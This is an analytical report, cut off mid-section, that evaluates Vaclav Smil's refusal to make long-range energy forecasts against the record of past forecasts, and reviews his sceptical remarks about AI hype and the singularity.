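# Vaclav Smil's skepticism about long-range forecasts of energy, technology and AI

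## Smil's refusal to forecast and the failed forecasts behind it

Vaclav Smil is a Czech-Canadian scholar of energy and a professor emeritus at the University of Manitoba. He studied natural sciences in Prague, emigrated to the United States in 1969, took a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University and moved to Canada in 1972. His research covers energy, environmental and population change, and food production, according to DeSmog's *Vaclav Smil*. His first book, on China's energy, appeared in 1976, and by about 2007 the journalist Robert Bryce had counted 25. The best known include *Energy at the Crossroads* (2003), *Energy and Civilization* (2017) and *How the World Really Works* (2022). Science magazine, in the headline of a 2018 profile, credited him with quietly shaping how the world thinks about energy.

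Since at least 2000 Smil has argued that long-range forecasts of energy and technology nearly always fail, and he says he refuses to make them. In this report, a long-range forecast is a prediction about a date ten or more years ahead; many of his examples look 20 to 30 years ahead. He mainly criticizes point forecasts, which predict a single number for a given date, such as a country's energy use in 2030. Most of the numbers are for primary energy, which is energy as taken from nature (coal, oil, gas, sunlight, wind) before conversion to electricity or fuels. Others are for generating capacity in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large power station, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts.

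Many of the forecasts he attacks are about energy transitions, in which a new energy source replaces the dominant one across an economy. In a 2008 essay excerpted in The Hackensack's *Why We Will Be Using Fossil Fuels for Decades to Come* (2008), Smil measures a transition by the time a new source takes to go from its introduction to 20 or 30 percent of the market, or to the largest share.

People now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence. An AI timeline is a forecast, often a probability distribution, of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Many timelines concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters derive their timelines by extrapolating the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes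 a skilled person. Whether Smil's case applies to these forecasts depends first on how strong it is for energy, where he developed it.

### What he refuses and what he accepts

Smil argued against long-range energy forecasting in a 2000 paper, "Perils of Long-Range Energy Forecasting", and again in "Against Forecasting", a chapter of his 2003 book *Energy at the Crossroads*. In *Energy Futures* (2004), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, James MacKenzie quotes the book's advice that "We should abandon all detailed quantitative point forecasts" and gives total energy demand 20 years from now as an example. Nikiforuk (2013) reports in *Why Energy Experts Get Things Wrong So Often* that Smil allowed himself one prediction, which was that people will spend more time and money on "playing the future game" and most of their predictions will still be wrong.

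Although Smil refuses to forecast, MacKenzie notes that he sees value in two kinds of scenario. A contingency scenario examines what would follow if a given shock happened, without claiming that it will. Smil's examples are a worldwide depression and a conflagration in the Middle East. A no-regrets scenario sets out a course of action worth taking however the future turns out. Smil wants such scenarios to guide what he calls reconciliation with the biosphere. In *The Mother of All Headaches*, another review of the book, the economist Jeffrey Sachs reads Smil's preference slightly differently, as one for "normative scenarios", which describe what should happen instead of what is likely to.

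There is some evidence that contingency scenarios are useful. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) recount how a group at Royal Dutch Shell under Pierre Wack worked out alternative futures during the 1960s. Some were smooth, while in others a few oil-producing nations, especially Saudi Arabia, used their growing market power. When Arab producers imposed an oil embargo in 1973, Shell's managers responded more readily because they had already thought about the possibility, and they had not needed to know when it would happen.

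Smil has repeated the refusal several times since. In 2008, Pielke, Wigley and Green argued in *Dangerous assumptions*, published in Nature, that the emission scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) take most of the necessary improvement in energy technology for granted. Smil broadly agreed, but his letter in reply, *Long-range energy forecasts are no more than fairy tales* (2008), dismissed the IPCC's scenarios for 2100 altogether. He argued that even if one of them came close to the true total of energy demand, nobody would know the demand of each region and sector a century from now, and emissions depend on those details.

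In *Natural Gas* (2015), Smil wrote of his "steadfast refusal to engage in any long-term forecasting". Bart Hawkins Kreps, who quotes the line in Resilience's *Energy at any cost?* (2016), points out that Smil's next paragraph rules out a dominant role for natural gas during the whole of the twenty-first century, which looks like a long-range forecast.

### The failures he lists

Smil (2006) quantifies the failures of past forecasts in *Energy at the Crossroads*, background notes for a May 2006 OECD conference in Paris that share the title of his 2003 book. He declares that energy forecasts are not worth the cheapest paper they are printed on. He begins with Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel laureate who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission. In the early 1970s Seaborg expected that by 2000 nuclear fission would dominate the world's electricity supply, with a growing share from breeder reactors, which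 produce more fuel than they consume. He also expected commercial fusion and nuclear-propelled spaceships carrying men to Mars. Fission supplied roughly a sixth of the world's electricity in 2000, and neither commercial fusion nor human travel to Mars has been achieved.

The commission's own 1974 forecast put US nuclear capacity in 2000 at 1,200 GW. Smil gives the actual figure as 81.5 GW, less than 7 percent of the forecast, but his figure is too low. Federal statistics and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* both put it at about 98 GW. (The Academy credits a 1,200 GW forecast to the Energy Information Administration, but Congress did not create that agency until 1977, so if both mean the same forecast, Smil's attribution to the commission is more likely to be right.) Even by the corrected figure, the commission's forecast was about twelve times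 the actual capacity.

Smil criticizes forecasts by opponents of nuclear power just as harshly. Amory Lovins, the best-known advocate of small-scale renewable energy, published his vision of a "soft" energy path in 1976. According to Smil, Lovins expected renewables to supply 30 percent of US primary energy by 2000, or about 32 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Excluding large hydroelectric dams, they supplied 3.2 exajoules, a tenth of that. In 1980 Bent Sørensen forecast a 49 percent share by 2005, including 5 percent each from biogas and wind and 11 percent from solar cells. Smil gives the actual shares as zero for biogas, 0.04 percent for wind and 0.08 percent for solar cells. He seems to have swapped the last two, since American wind turbines generated far more electricity than solar cells in 2005, but both shares were far below one percent.

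The last example could only recently be checked. In 2004 OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, forecast that the price of oil would decline steadily to $20 a barrel by 2025. Within months the price was climbing, eventually past $70, and Smil mocked the forecast for this with 19 years still to run. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged a little under $70 in 2025. The size of the error depends on whether OPEC's $20 was in nominal or constant dollars, which Smil does not specify. The forecast was less than a third of the actual price if the dollars were nominal, and about half if they were 2004 dollars, since $20 then is about $34 after inflation. Either way the forecast was wrong, but by much less than the nuclear and solar forecasts.

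Smil's 2008 essay, excerpted in Achgut's *Energie Realismus*, adds an example from a more conventional industry, natural gas. Widely cited forecasts in the early 1980s were that gas would supply half of the world's energy by 2000, but its share in 2008 was about 24 percent.

### Was Lovins forecasting at all?

Lovins's defenders have a good reply to Smil. Craig and colleagues distinguish forecasts of what is likely if current trends continue from studies of what is possible if a society makes certain choices, and they put Lovins's work in the second group. He drew up the soft path to show that a low-energy future was feasible for the United States and to argue that the country would be better off choosing it. Because the country did not choose it, the fact that renewables fell far short of 30 percent is weak evidence about what would have happened if it had.

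The reply is especially awkward for Smil. If Sachs reads him correctly, Smil wants descriptions of what should happen in place of forecasts, yet he treats Lovins's description as a failed prediction. But the reply does not clear Lovins completely, because calling a path feasible and affordable is a factual claim. Some doubt about that claim is reasonable when the actual contribution was a tenth of the one envisaged, even with two oil shocks to encourage it.

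On total demand, meanwhile, Lovins did better than almost anyone. His scenario hit US energy use at the end of the century nearly exactly, at a time when most forecasters expected far more. He had the direction wrong, since he drew consumption as falling by then, while in fact it rose by 1.7 percent a year through the 1990s. He had the mix wrong too. Craig and colleagues give renewables 26 percent in his scenario for 2000 and 7 percent in reality, a smaller gap than Smil's, presumably because they count large dams. (The shares they print for the scenario add up to only 75 percent, so the 26 is not firm.)

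Experts at the time disagreed about the quality of Lovins's analysis. In a survey that Craig and colleagues reprint, Martin Greenberger's team asked nearly 200 energy specialists to grade a set of energy studies from A to E. Specialists who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's analysis an E, while those with environmental sympathies gave it an A-minus. Both groups rated its influence at or near the top.

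### Are the examples representative?

Smil chose his examples because they were badly wrong. He could have compiled such a list even if most forecasts had been accurate, so the list alone cannot show that forecasts nearly always fail. Showing that would require a set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out.

Craig and colleagues come close to this for one quantity, American primary energy use in 2000. They added the actual figure to a graph of dozens of projections summarised in a 1979 review by the US Department of Energy. It lay at the very bottom of the range, lower than almost every forecaster had considered plausible. They then looked at several well-known forecasts individually. The research institute Resources for the Future combined trends with engineering judgment in 1963. Dupree and West extrapolated the growth of the preceding decades in the last official forecast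 before the 1973 embargo, and Dupree revised the figure two years after the embargo. Hudson and Jorgenson used an econometric model, which estimates from past data how consumption responds to prices and income.

| Forecast | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 (medium projection) | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree's revision, 1975 | 172 | +67% |
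| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | +63% |
| Actual use | 103 | |

Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out to be about right, but their forecast of consumption was still more than 60 percent too high because the relation between prices and consumption had changed. The 1963 forecast was correct for 1980, but only because consumption grew faster than predicted before the embargo and more slowly afterwards, and the two errors canceled. Anyone who checked the forecast in 1980 would therefore have had too much confidence in it.

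This evidence supports Smil, but less strongly than the number of failed forecasts suggests. The forecasts in the 1979 review all concern the same quantity in one country and one year, and nearly all were wrong because Americans unexpectedly learned to use energy more efficiently after the oil shocks. They are therefore not dozens of independent tests. Some narrower forecasts also did well. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission correctly concluded that growth in electricity demand would slow, partly because nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had an air conditioner. The commission's forecasts of peak demand from 1988 onward were generally within 5 percent.

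Craig and colleagues agree that no method can consistently forecast long-run energy demand accurately, and Koomey later made the same point to federal officials in *My webinar for DOE + EPA today*. But they draw a different lesson from the record, counting a forecast as useful if it leads people to change course, even when the change makes the forecast false. They advise planners to work with many scenarios and choose strategies that depend less on any of them, which is close to what Smil recommends.

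Mullins (2018) checked a broader sample in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy selected 17 documents dated between 1964 and 2000, among them *The Limits to Growth* and the IPCC's first assessment. One of them only cited other people's forecasts, so Mullins's team worked from 16. They extracted 769 forecasts with a span of ten years or more, found 761 precise enough to assess, and were able to check 435. Of these 435, 128 were about technology and only 32 about energy; most of the others were about population or the economy. The team counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's span before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Where forecasters gave a range of dates, the team used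 that range.

By this rule 152 of the 435 succeeded, or 35 percent. The method made a considerable difference:

| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert judgment | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Two other categories contained too few forecasts to support any conclusions. One of the eight forecasts based on analysis of other sources succeeded, as did all seven from a single agricultural study that mixed several methods.

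Mullins estimates that random guessing would have succeeded 21 percent of the time and concludes that every method beats a guess. The test can't support that conclusion, because Mullins checked whether any method did significantly worse than guessing, and a method can pass without doing any better. The success rates for trends, models and scenarios are high enough to support the conclusion for those methods anyway, but the rate for expert judgment is below 21 percent. Energy forecasts succeeded 31 percent of the time, but with only 32 of them, the difference from guessing could easily be luck.

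Forecasts for exactly ten years ahead succeeded 34 percent of the time, those for 11 to 20 years 33 percent, and those for more than 20 years 36 percent. These rates are similar, but the rule for success was more lenient for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast counted as correct if it came true within a six-year window, while a thirty-year forecast had an eighteen-year window. Accuracy may therefore still have fallen as forecasts looked further ahead.

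A hit rate of 35 percent suggests that "long-range forecasts nearly always fail" is too strong a claim about forecasts in general. But the sample includes some very easy predictions, such as that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000, and a few from 1964 about things that apparently existed already. Smil objects to forecasts that give detailed numbers for a given date, so the forecasts of US energy use are a closer comparison.

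In nearly all of Smil's examples, somebody expected a new source of energy to grow much faster than it did, and the direction of these errors is the least representative thing about them. In Mullins's whole sample, predicted events were as likely to come early as late. Forecasts for renewables in recent decades have often been too low. Nikiforuk, who is sympathetic to Smil, reports that in 2009 Germany's Renewable Energy Agency reviewed over 50 forecasts from the previous couple of decades and found that almost all had underestimated the growth of renewables in Europe. Solar, wind and biogas reached the predicted levels years early and went on to exceed them by several hundred percent. LSE's *Book Review* (2022), a critical review of Smil's 2022 book, also faults mainstream energy forecasts for underestimating renewables and adds that industry insiders, not green planners, made them.

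These underestimates are also failed forecasts, so they support Smil's case against forecasting, but they do not support a second idea that his list encourages, that new energy sources reliably arrive later than people expect. Solar power has since grown faster than many official projections, while nuclear power has continued to fall short of expectations. AEI, an American think tank, noted in 2025 that actual nuclear growth had trailed all of the International Energy Agency's normative scenarios since 2010.

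## Why he expects long-range forecasts to fail, and how his own expectations fared

### Breakthroughs, shocks and wishful thinking

In his 2006 notes for the OECD conference, Smil says that engineers mostly make gradual improvements to existing machines, and that occasionally, at unpredictable intervals, a burst of invention introduces new ones. He dates the largest burst to 1867–1914, which produced electricity supply, steam turbines, internal combustion engines, cheap steel and synthetic fertilizer. A smaller burst in the 1930s and 1940s brought gas turbines, nuclear fission, electronic computers and semiconductors. These inventions last a very long time. The steam turbine was 120 years old when Smil wrote, and its basic design had not changed. Gasoline engines had made more than 80 percent of their progress by 1910.

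Forecasters can extrapolate gradual improvement but can't predict sudden bursts of it. Smil's example is an IPCC estimate that disposing of a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $130 in 2095. He compares this to predicting in 1917, from only a conceptual outline, what an industrial process would cost in 2006. But the argument also undermines confident predictions of slow change, because nobody can rule out an unpredictable burst in the next twenty years.

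Forecasters also leave out political and economic shocks. In a 2011 essay for American Scientist, Smil recalls that around 1960 Western utilities expected electricity demand to keep growing by double digits every year, and many planned to meet it with nuclear power. Twenty years later the Iranian revolution had pushed up the price of oil, growth in electricity demand had fallen to low single digits, and only France was still seriously pursuing nuclear power. Then oil prices collapsed in 1985 and Americans started buying SUVs. Smil expected the Fukushima accident of March 2011 to hold back nuclear power for a long time.

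He also blames the forecasters' motives. People who promote an energy source compete for limited research money, and he thinks this leads them to promise that success is close. He likens them to the inventor in *Gulliver's Travels* who has spent eight years trying to extract sunbeams from cucumbers and asks for eight more. His 2006 notes include a real case, the American fast breeder reactor. In 1967 its backers proposed to complete a demonstration plant by 1975 for $100 million. By 1972 they expected to finish in 1982 for $675 million, and in 1983 the government abandoned the project.

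### "No Moore's law for energy systems"

Smil's main argument is that large energy systems take decades to change. Natural gas took about 60 years from the start of commercial extraction in the early 1870s to reach 5 percent of the world energy market, and another 55 years to reach 25 percent. Even in the United States, which pioneered its use, the two stages took 53 and 31 years. Suppliers had to secure enough gas, build pipelines and bring down the cost, while their customers already owned equipment that burned other fuels.

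The task of replacing an energy source also grows as the world uses more energy. When coal overtook wood and other plant fuels in the 1890s, the world was using fossil fuels at a rate of about 600 GW. By 2005 the rate was 12,000 GW, so a complete replacement would have to supply twenty times as much power as fossil fuels did in the 1890s.

This is what Smil means when he writes that "there is no Moore's law for energy systems". Moore's law holds that the number of components on a microchip doubles at regular intervals, which the chip engineer Gordon Moore put at one year in 1965 and two years in 1975. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse*, Smil says the interval later settled at about 18 months, a hundredfold increase every ten years.

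He complains in that essay that people have come to expect similar progress everywhere. By his calculations, American corn yields have risen by 2 percent a year since 1950. The efficiency of steam-powered generators rose by about 1.5 percent a year during the twentieth century, and that of indoor lighting by 2.6 percent a year between 1881 and 2014. At 2 percent a year, doubling takes 35 years. But Smil acknowledges that shrinking electronic components made photovoltaic cells cheaper. So at least one energy technology shared in the rapid progress of microchips, and it turned out to be the most important one for his forecasts.

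### The ethanol example

Smil also warns against confusing a demonstration plant with an established industry. In 2005 the Canadian company Iogen, the leader in making ethanol from straw and wood pulp, produced 40 tonnes a day at its demonstration plant. Supplying 10 percent of Canada's liquid fuel would have taken 28,000 tonnes a day, or 700 times Iogen's output. Supplying 10 percent of the world's would have taken nearly 26,000 times Iogen's output. Smil concluded that this kind of ethanol would obviously take a while to become an important fuel.

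How long it would take depends on how fast production doubles. A 700-fold increase is about 9.5 doublings, and a 26,000-fold increase is about 14.7. Multiplying by the doubling time gives the number of years:

| Production doubles every | Years to 10% of Canada's fuel | Years to 10% of the world's fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 15 |
| 2 years | 19 | 29 |
| 3 years | 28 | 44 |
| 5 years | 47 | 73 |

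An optimist and a skeptic can therefore agree that the gap is 700-fold and still disagree about whether closing it will take nine years or nearly fifty. They disagree about the doubling time, which can't be inferred from the size of the gap. Solar power has since closed a gap of the same size, while ethanol from straw and wood remains a marginal fuel. The world generated roughly 4 terawatt-hours (4 billion kilowatt-hours) of solar electricity in 2005. In 2025 it generated 2,778 terawatt-hours, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), about 700 times as much.

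The 2006 notes contain a better argument against biofuels, which is that they need too much land however fast the number of ethanol plants grows. A square metre of American corn yields an average of only 0.22 watts as ethanol. Running American transport on corn ethanol would take about 390 million hectares, slightly more than twice the country's cultivated land. Straw would help only a little, because farmers have to leave part of it on the fields to protect the soil. By comparison, sunlight reaches the ground at an average of about 170 watts per square metre, and the best solar cells of 2005 could convert about 30 of those watts to electricity.

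### Is "slow" also a forecast?

The main objection to Smil is that predicting slow change is also forecasting. In a review for Resilience, Kreps finds two forecasts in the same book besides the one about natural gas: that energy demand will inevitably grow and that the world will depend on fossil fuels for decades. Smil calls such expectations "basic contours of coming development".

Kreps does not think these are cautious assumptions. Earlier transitions were slow partly because coal and oil stayed cheap, so people added each new fuel to the old ones. If fossil fuels became expensive, total demand might level off or fall, and renewables could then gain market share much faster than any earlier source did.

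In Smil's defence, it is easier to predict correctly that something will not happen by 2030 than to name the year in which it will. He also gives few exact numbers, and his strongest criticism is of people who do. But predictions of this kind can still be wrong, and Smil bases his on past trends, as many of the forecasters he criticizes did. Some of his claims are also very strong, such as his 2022 statement, quoted in the Canadian magazine The Walrus, that completely decarbonizing the world economy by 2050 is conceivable only with "unthinkable global economic retreat".

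### How his 2006 expectations fared

Several expectations in Smil's 2006 notes can now be compared with twenty years of evidence. One was that for two or three decades, no technique then under development could rival the established ones, which included steam turbines, combustion engines, hydroelectric power, gas turbines and nuclear fission.

He was wrong about fission. Solar generation rose from 256 TWh in 2015 to 2,778 TWh in 2025, doubling about every three years, and Ember expects both solar and wind to overtake nuclear power in 2026. Solar cells can be counted as "under development" in 2006 because they supplied almost no electricity then and he treats them in his notes as a technology that still needed research to succeed, though Smil could reply that they were already on sale. He was right about steam turbines, since coal plants, which depend on them, still generated almost four times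 as much electricity as solar in 2025.

His expectation about costs was less accurate. He wrote that new energy techniques would not follow "simplistic notions" of exponentially falling costs, and noted that the price of silicon for solar cells had more than doubled. Since 2010, the cost of solar electricity has fallen by 89 percent and that of onshore wind by 71 percent, according to International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures in TaiyangNews' *IRENA*. The solar decline averages nearly 14 percent a year. In *Moore's Curse*, Smil had given 1.5 to 3 percent as the usual rate outside microchips.

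IRENA's report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) puts the cost of electricity from new plants at $44 per megawatt-hour for solar and $33 for onshore wind. Grid batteries cost about 95 percent less than in 2010. The solar and wind figures leave out most of the cost of extra power lines and backup. Costs are also falling more slowly, and the agency expects smaller reductions up to 2035. Even so, the cost of solar power fell roughly exponentially for more than a decade, which Smil had said would not happen.

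He has done better on cars. He called it "a pretty safe bet" that gasoline and diesel engines would dominate the car market for decades. The International Energy Agency reports in *Global EV Outlook 2026* that electric cars made up a quarter of new cars sold in 2025 but only about 5 percent of all cars on the road. About a third of the electric cars sold were hybrids, which also have combustion engines. In China, however, almost 55 percent of cars sold were already electric. The agency's scenarios put the electric share of worldwide sales at around 50 percent in 2035, so Smil's bet may hold for close to three decades and then fail.

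Electric cars are harder to reconcile with another of his claims, that new energy converters always need many decades to take more than 15 to 20 percent of their market. In 2011 he called electric cars the latest in a series of infatuations that had included biofuels and hydrogen. They passed 20 percent of new car sales within about 14 years, though they are still far below that share of cars on the road.

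The same 2011 essay contrasts the tiny contribution of wind and solar with the targets that governments and advocates had set. Germany aimed to get 35 percent of its electricity from renewables by 2020 and reached about 45 percent. Another target was for the United States to get 30 percent of its electricity from wind by 2030. The country will almost certainly miss that target, since wind supplied only about a tenth of its electricity in 2025.

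Smil gave nuclear fusion virtually no chance of making a substantial contribution within 50 years and thought it extremely unlikely to help before 2050. No fusion plant sells electricity yet, though 2050 is still far off. His doubts about hydrogen cars and carbon storage have also held up. He calculated that storing a tenth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions would require pumping a larger volume underground each year than the oil industry extracts, and he did not believe anyone could build such an industry within a generation.

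He also deserves credit for arguing in 2006 that solar power should receive the most research money. Sunlight reaches the earth at nearly 10,000 times the rate at which people used energy in 2005. Even generous estimates of what engineers could capture from wind, waves or rivers were all below that rate of use. Yet in 2004 the IEA's member countries spent $3.1 billion on fission research and $700 million on fusion, nearly twice what they spent on solar cells, a disparity Smil called inexcusable.

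He identified the most promising energy source but badly underestimated how quickly it would become cheap. In these examples, he did well when he reasoned from physical limits, such as the supply of sunlight or the land that ethanol requires, and worse when he assumed that new technologies would improve as slowly as old ones had.

### The International Energy Agency's scenarios

Official forecasters underestimated solar power too. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, of LUT University in Finland, compared the scenarios in the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. In their summary for pv magazine, they report that the total energy demand projections were largely accurate but the solar projections were far too low.

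The agency's most ambitious scenario, published in 2022, shows how the world might reach net-zero emissions by 2050. In it, solar installations peak at 657 GW a year in 2040. The world installed 647 GW in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember*, coming within 2 percent of that peak fifteen years early. This is all the more striking because the scenario described what should happen to reach net zero.

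In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke (2025) looks at the same data and separates scenarios based on current policy from those built around a climate goal. The current-policy scenarios tracked energy demand well, while the goal-based ones showed demand leveling off from about 2020, which did not happen. The agency's 2006 to 2008 outlooks also projected a huge expansion of coal power, but it had substantially reduced that projection by 2010.

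The demand forecasts were fairly accurate, which is a problem for Smil because he singled out such forecasts as ones to abandon. Extrapolation worked because world demand rose in almost a straight line over these decades, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic. It had not worked for American demand after 1973. Smil can still point out that the forecasts got the totals about right but important components badly wrong.

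The errors in solar forecasts complicate his explanation that advocates forecast what they want. Teske, in *IEA World Energy Outlook*, attributes the agency's errors partly to biases that led it to overestimate fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture. If Teske is right, wishful thinking can favour established industries as well as new ones. Lopez and his colleagues have their own preference, for a fully renewable energy system, and suggest that the world may install 3,000 GW of solar a year during the 2030s, more than four times the 2025 figure.

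### Have renewables replaced fossil fuels?

Smil replies to his critics that renewables have so far added to fossil fuels without replacing them. Arno Kopecky, who profiled Smil in The Walrus, heard him argue this at a 2023 lecture in Vancouver sponsored by Shell and other oil and gas interests. Smil said that the fossil share of primary energy had fallen from 86 to 82 percent in 25 years, while the amount of fossil fuel burned had "massively increased".

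Fossil fuels supplied 86.2 percent of primary energy in 2025, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). This is a record low by the method now used by the Energy Institute, which compiles the statistics. The figure is not directly comparable with Smil's 82 percent because the institute has changed how it counts wind and solar electricity. It used to count the amount of fossil fuel needed to generate the same electricity, but now counts only the electricity itself, which makes the renewable share smaller.

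Iancu Daramus, who wrote the critical LSE review, objects to Smil's use of primary energy for a related reason. Smil notes that decades of German energy policy reduced the fossil share of the country's primary energy only from about 84 to 78 percent. Daramus accepts the numbers but calls them highly misleading, because most of the energy in fossil fuels escapes as heat and doesn't need to be replaced. He recommends looking at electricity, and especially at what supplies the growth in demand. In 2021 wind and solar met 30 percent of that growth.

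By 2025 they met 99 percent of it, and Ember found that electricity generation from fossil fuels fell by 0.2 percent. Carbon Brief's *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (2026) reports that Ember attributes earlier declines to economic crises and other one-off events. Smil's answer is therefore starting to look out of date for electricity.

It still holds for energy as a whole. The world used more coal, oil and gas in 2025 than ever before. Renewables added 3.3 exajoules to the annual supply, more than any other single source, but the three fossil fuels together added 6.0, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The objection about wasted heat applies to the fossil share but not to the record consumption, because the way statisticians count solar power doesn't change how much fossil fuel the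 world used.

Kopecky argues that the pace of change is now almost entirely a matter of political will, and that Smil wrongly treats it as a fact of nature. At the lecture, Kopecky asked whether the American industrial response to the Second World War showed that societies can change faster than their recent past suggests. Smil replied that the cases were not comparable, because climate change does not put people in mortal danger as the war did. His reply is a judgment about what governments will feel forced to do, which energy statistics and thermodynamics cannot settle.

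Evans and Nam (2025, *IEA*) report that fossil fuel use peaks before 2030 in the IEA's November 2025 outlook if governments carry out their stated policies. The agency considers coal use to be at or close to its peak. Coal use also seemed to have peaked in 2014, but by 2025 it was 2.8 percent higher.

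## What Smil says about artificial intelligence and its electricity demand

Smil's published remarks on AI would fill only a few pages, and most are asides in arguments about other subjects. He had stopped giving interviews to journalists by the time The Walrus profiled him, which may be one reason there are so few remarks.

### The singularity in his books

In writing about AI, Smil usually criticizes the idea of the singularity, in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and sets off change so rapid that it breaks with all earlier history. He was already criticizing it in *Growth* (2019), according to a review in The New Atlantis. At the start of *How the World Really Works* (2022), he tells readers not to expect "an infatuation with astonishingly transformative powers of artificial intelligence".

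In the title of the book's last chapter, Smil places the future "Between Apocalypse and Singularity". He calls both outcomes absolutes and describes himself as agnostic about the distant future. But he also writes that there will be "no arrival at any singularity" and, if people use what they know with determination, no early end of days either. He expects the fundamentals of life not to change drastically for 20 to 30 years, with steel, cement, ammonia and plastics still the main materials and tractors still working the grain fields. These are long-range forecasts, like his expectation that energy transitions will be slow. They also leave room for AI to change a great deal of office work or science while the main materials and farm machinery stay the same.

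Smil gives AI so little space because he thinks modern life rests on materials. In *The Modern World Can’t Exist Without These Four Ingredients*, a Time article adapted from the book, he points out that rich societies managed without microchips until the 1970s, whereas nearly half of humanity depends on food grown with synthetic ammonia. Making the four materials takes about 17 percent of the world's energy supply. He argues that as long as that energy comes from fossil fuels, no AI designs or apps will end civilization's dependence on fossil fuels. Advisor Perspectives' *We’re Living in a Material World* (2022) quotes his complaint about a "new tech crowd" that compares every technical change to electronics, above all to mobile phones.

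The argument shows that people could survive without computers, but it doesn't show that computers change little. Smil himself credits microprocessors with much of modern globalization, including satellite navigation, goods tracking and integrated financial markets, according to a chapter summary in Book Summaries' *How the World Really Works*.

According to the same summary, Smil also argues that the COVID-19 pandemic exposed the claims made for AI as empty. Digital technology did not prevent or control the disease, and rich countries fell back on quarantine, a medieval method. This is fair criticism of what AI could do in 2020, but weak evidence about what later systems will do.

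Smil's book about hype and failure, *Invention and Innovation*, covers AI in about two pages. He concludes that AI's progress "must be measured across decades and generations". He grants that machines have done impressively on some relatively easy tasks, but thinks most of what makes up intelligence remains far beyond them. The book came out in February 2023, so he probably wrote this before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

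### His replies to Kurzweil and Andreessen

Smil discussed large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in a 2024 essay for the Swiss bank Pictet. In *Innovation with grains of salt*, he urges "deep scepticism or at least abundant caution" about innovation in general and considers the claims made for AI the most exaggerated.

Smil directs most of his scorn at Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and former director of engineering at Google. Kurzweil announced in 2005 that the singularity was near, and in a book published in June 2024 he put it no later than 2045. He also predicts that sometime between 2029 and 2035, people who look after their health and use new therapies will stop facing a higher risk of death each year as they age. Smil responds sarcastically that readers need only hang on until 2029 to enjoy eternal life on a planet ruled by AI. He exaggerates this prediction, since people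 whose annual risk of death stays constant still die eventually. Kurzweil does promise immortality elsewhere in the book, but by merging human minds with software.

Kurzweil's confidence comes from what he calls "a fifty-year-old exponential trend", in a passage quoted by The New Republic's *The Prophet*. He chiefly means the falling cost of computation. Smil does not dispute that trend. Smil writes in his essay that invention has not generally accelerated over the past 150 years, but he calls computing "the single most important exception". In his earlier 2022 book, he compared Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors in 1971, with a processor AMD released in 2019, which had 39.5 billion. That is a 17-million-fold increase, or a doubling every two years for almost half a century.

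The two men therefore disagree about whether rapid progress in computing will spread to medicine and the rest of the economy. Smil doubts that it will, because it mostly has not so far. The world still makes steel in blast furnaces, processes cement in rotary kilns, flies between continents on gas turbines and moves freight in diesel ships, much as it did fifty years ago. "The world of 2024 is just a version of the world of 1974", he writes, and he considers gradual gains in efficiency the most consequential innovations since then. American Affairs' *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review of *Invention and Innovation*, describes a growing group of scientists and investors who share the view that digital progress has hidden a slowdown elsewhere.

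Smil's comparison is accurate for heavy industry, but as a description of the whole world it depends on his choice of examples, which leaves out communication, office work and solar power. Computing, which AI runs on, is the one technology he exempts from slow change. The history of blast furnaces is therefore poor evidence of how fast AI will improve, though it is better evidence of how long AI would take to change steelmaking.

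Smil has replied to the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that AI will save the world and can improve everything people care about. Smil asks readers to list what they care about most and work out what AI will do for each item in five or ten years. His own list, based on the potential to save lives, is eliminating nuclear weapons, developing Africa's economy and ending malnutrition. He does not see language models "triggering fundamental transformations in society, crime, or politics", and wonders whether they will do more than write personalized rejection letters and draw cartoons in the style of Picasso.

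The list works well as an answer to "everything we care about", because governments and armies stand in the way of all three goals, but it is too strict a test of whether a technology is transformative. Electricity and antibiotics would fail it, since neither has rid the world of nuclear weapons. Ammonia synthesis has done more to reduce hunger than perhaps any other invention, yet Smil still counts malnutrition among the unsolved problems. His doubt about language models is itself a prediction, but it would be hard to prove wrong because he gives no date and does not define a fundamental transformation.

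### The 2026 webinar on AI and energy

Smil's longest discussion of AI, in a webinar for Fundación Bankinter, a Spanish foundation that studies innovation, concerns the electricity it uses. The foundation's pages are undated, but Manzano (2026), in *Webinar Vaclav Smil*, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list on 21 January 2026, and You On AI's *Fifty-Gigawatt Requirement* places the event in February. The account below is based on the foundation's written summary, not a transcript, so the wording and some of the mistakes may not be Smil's.

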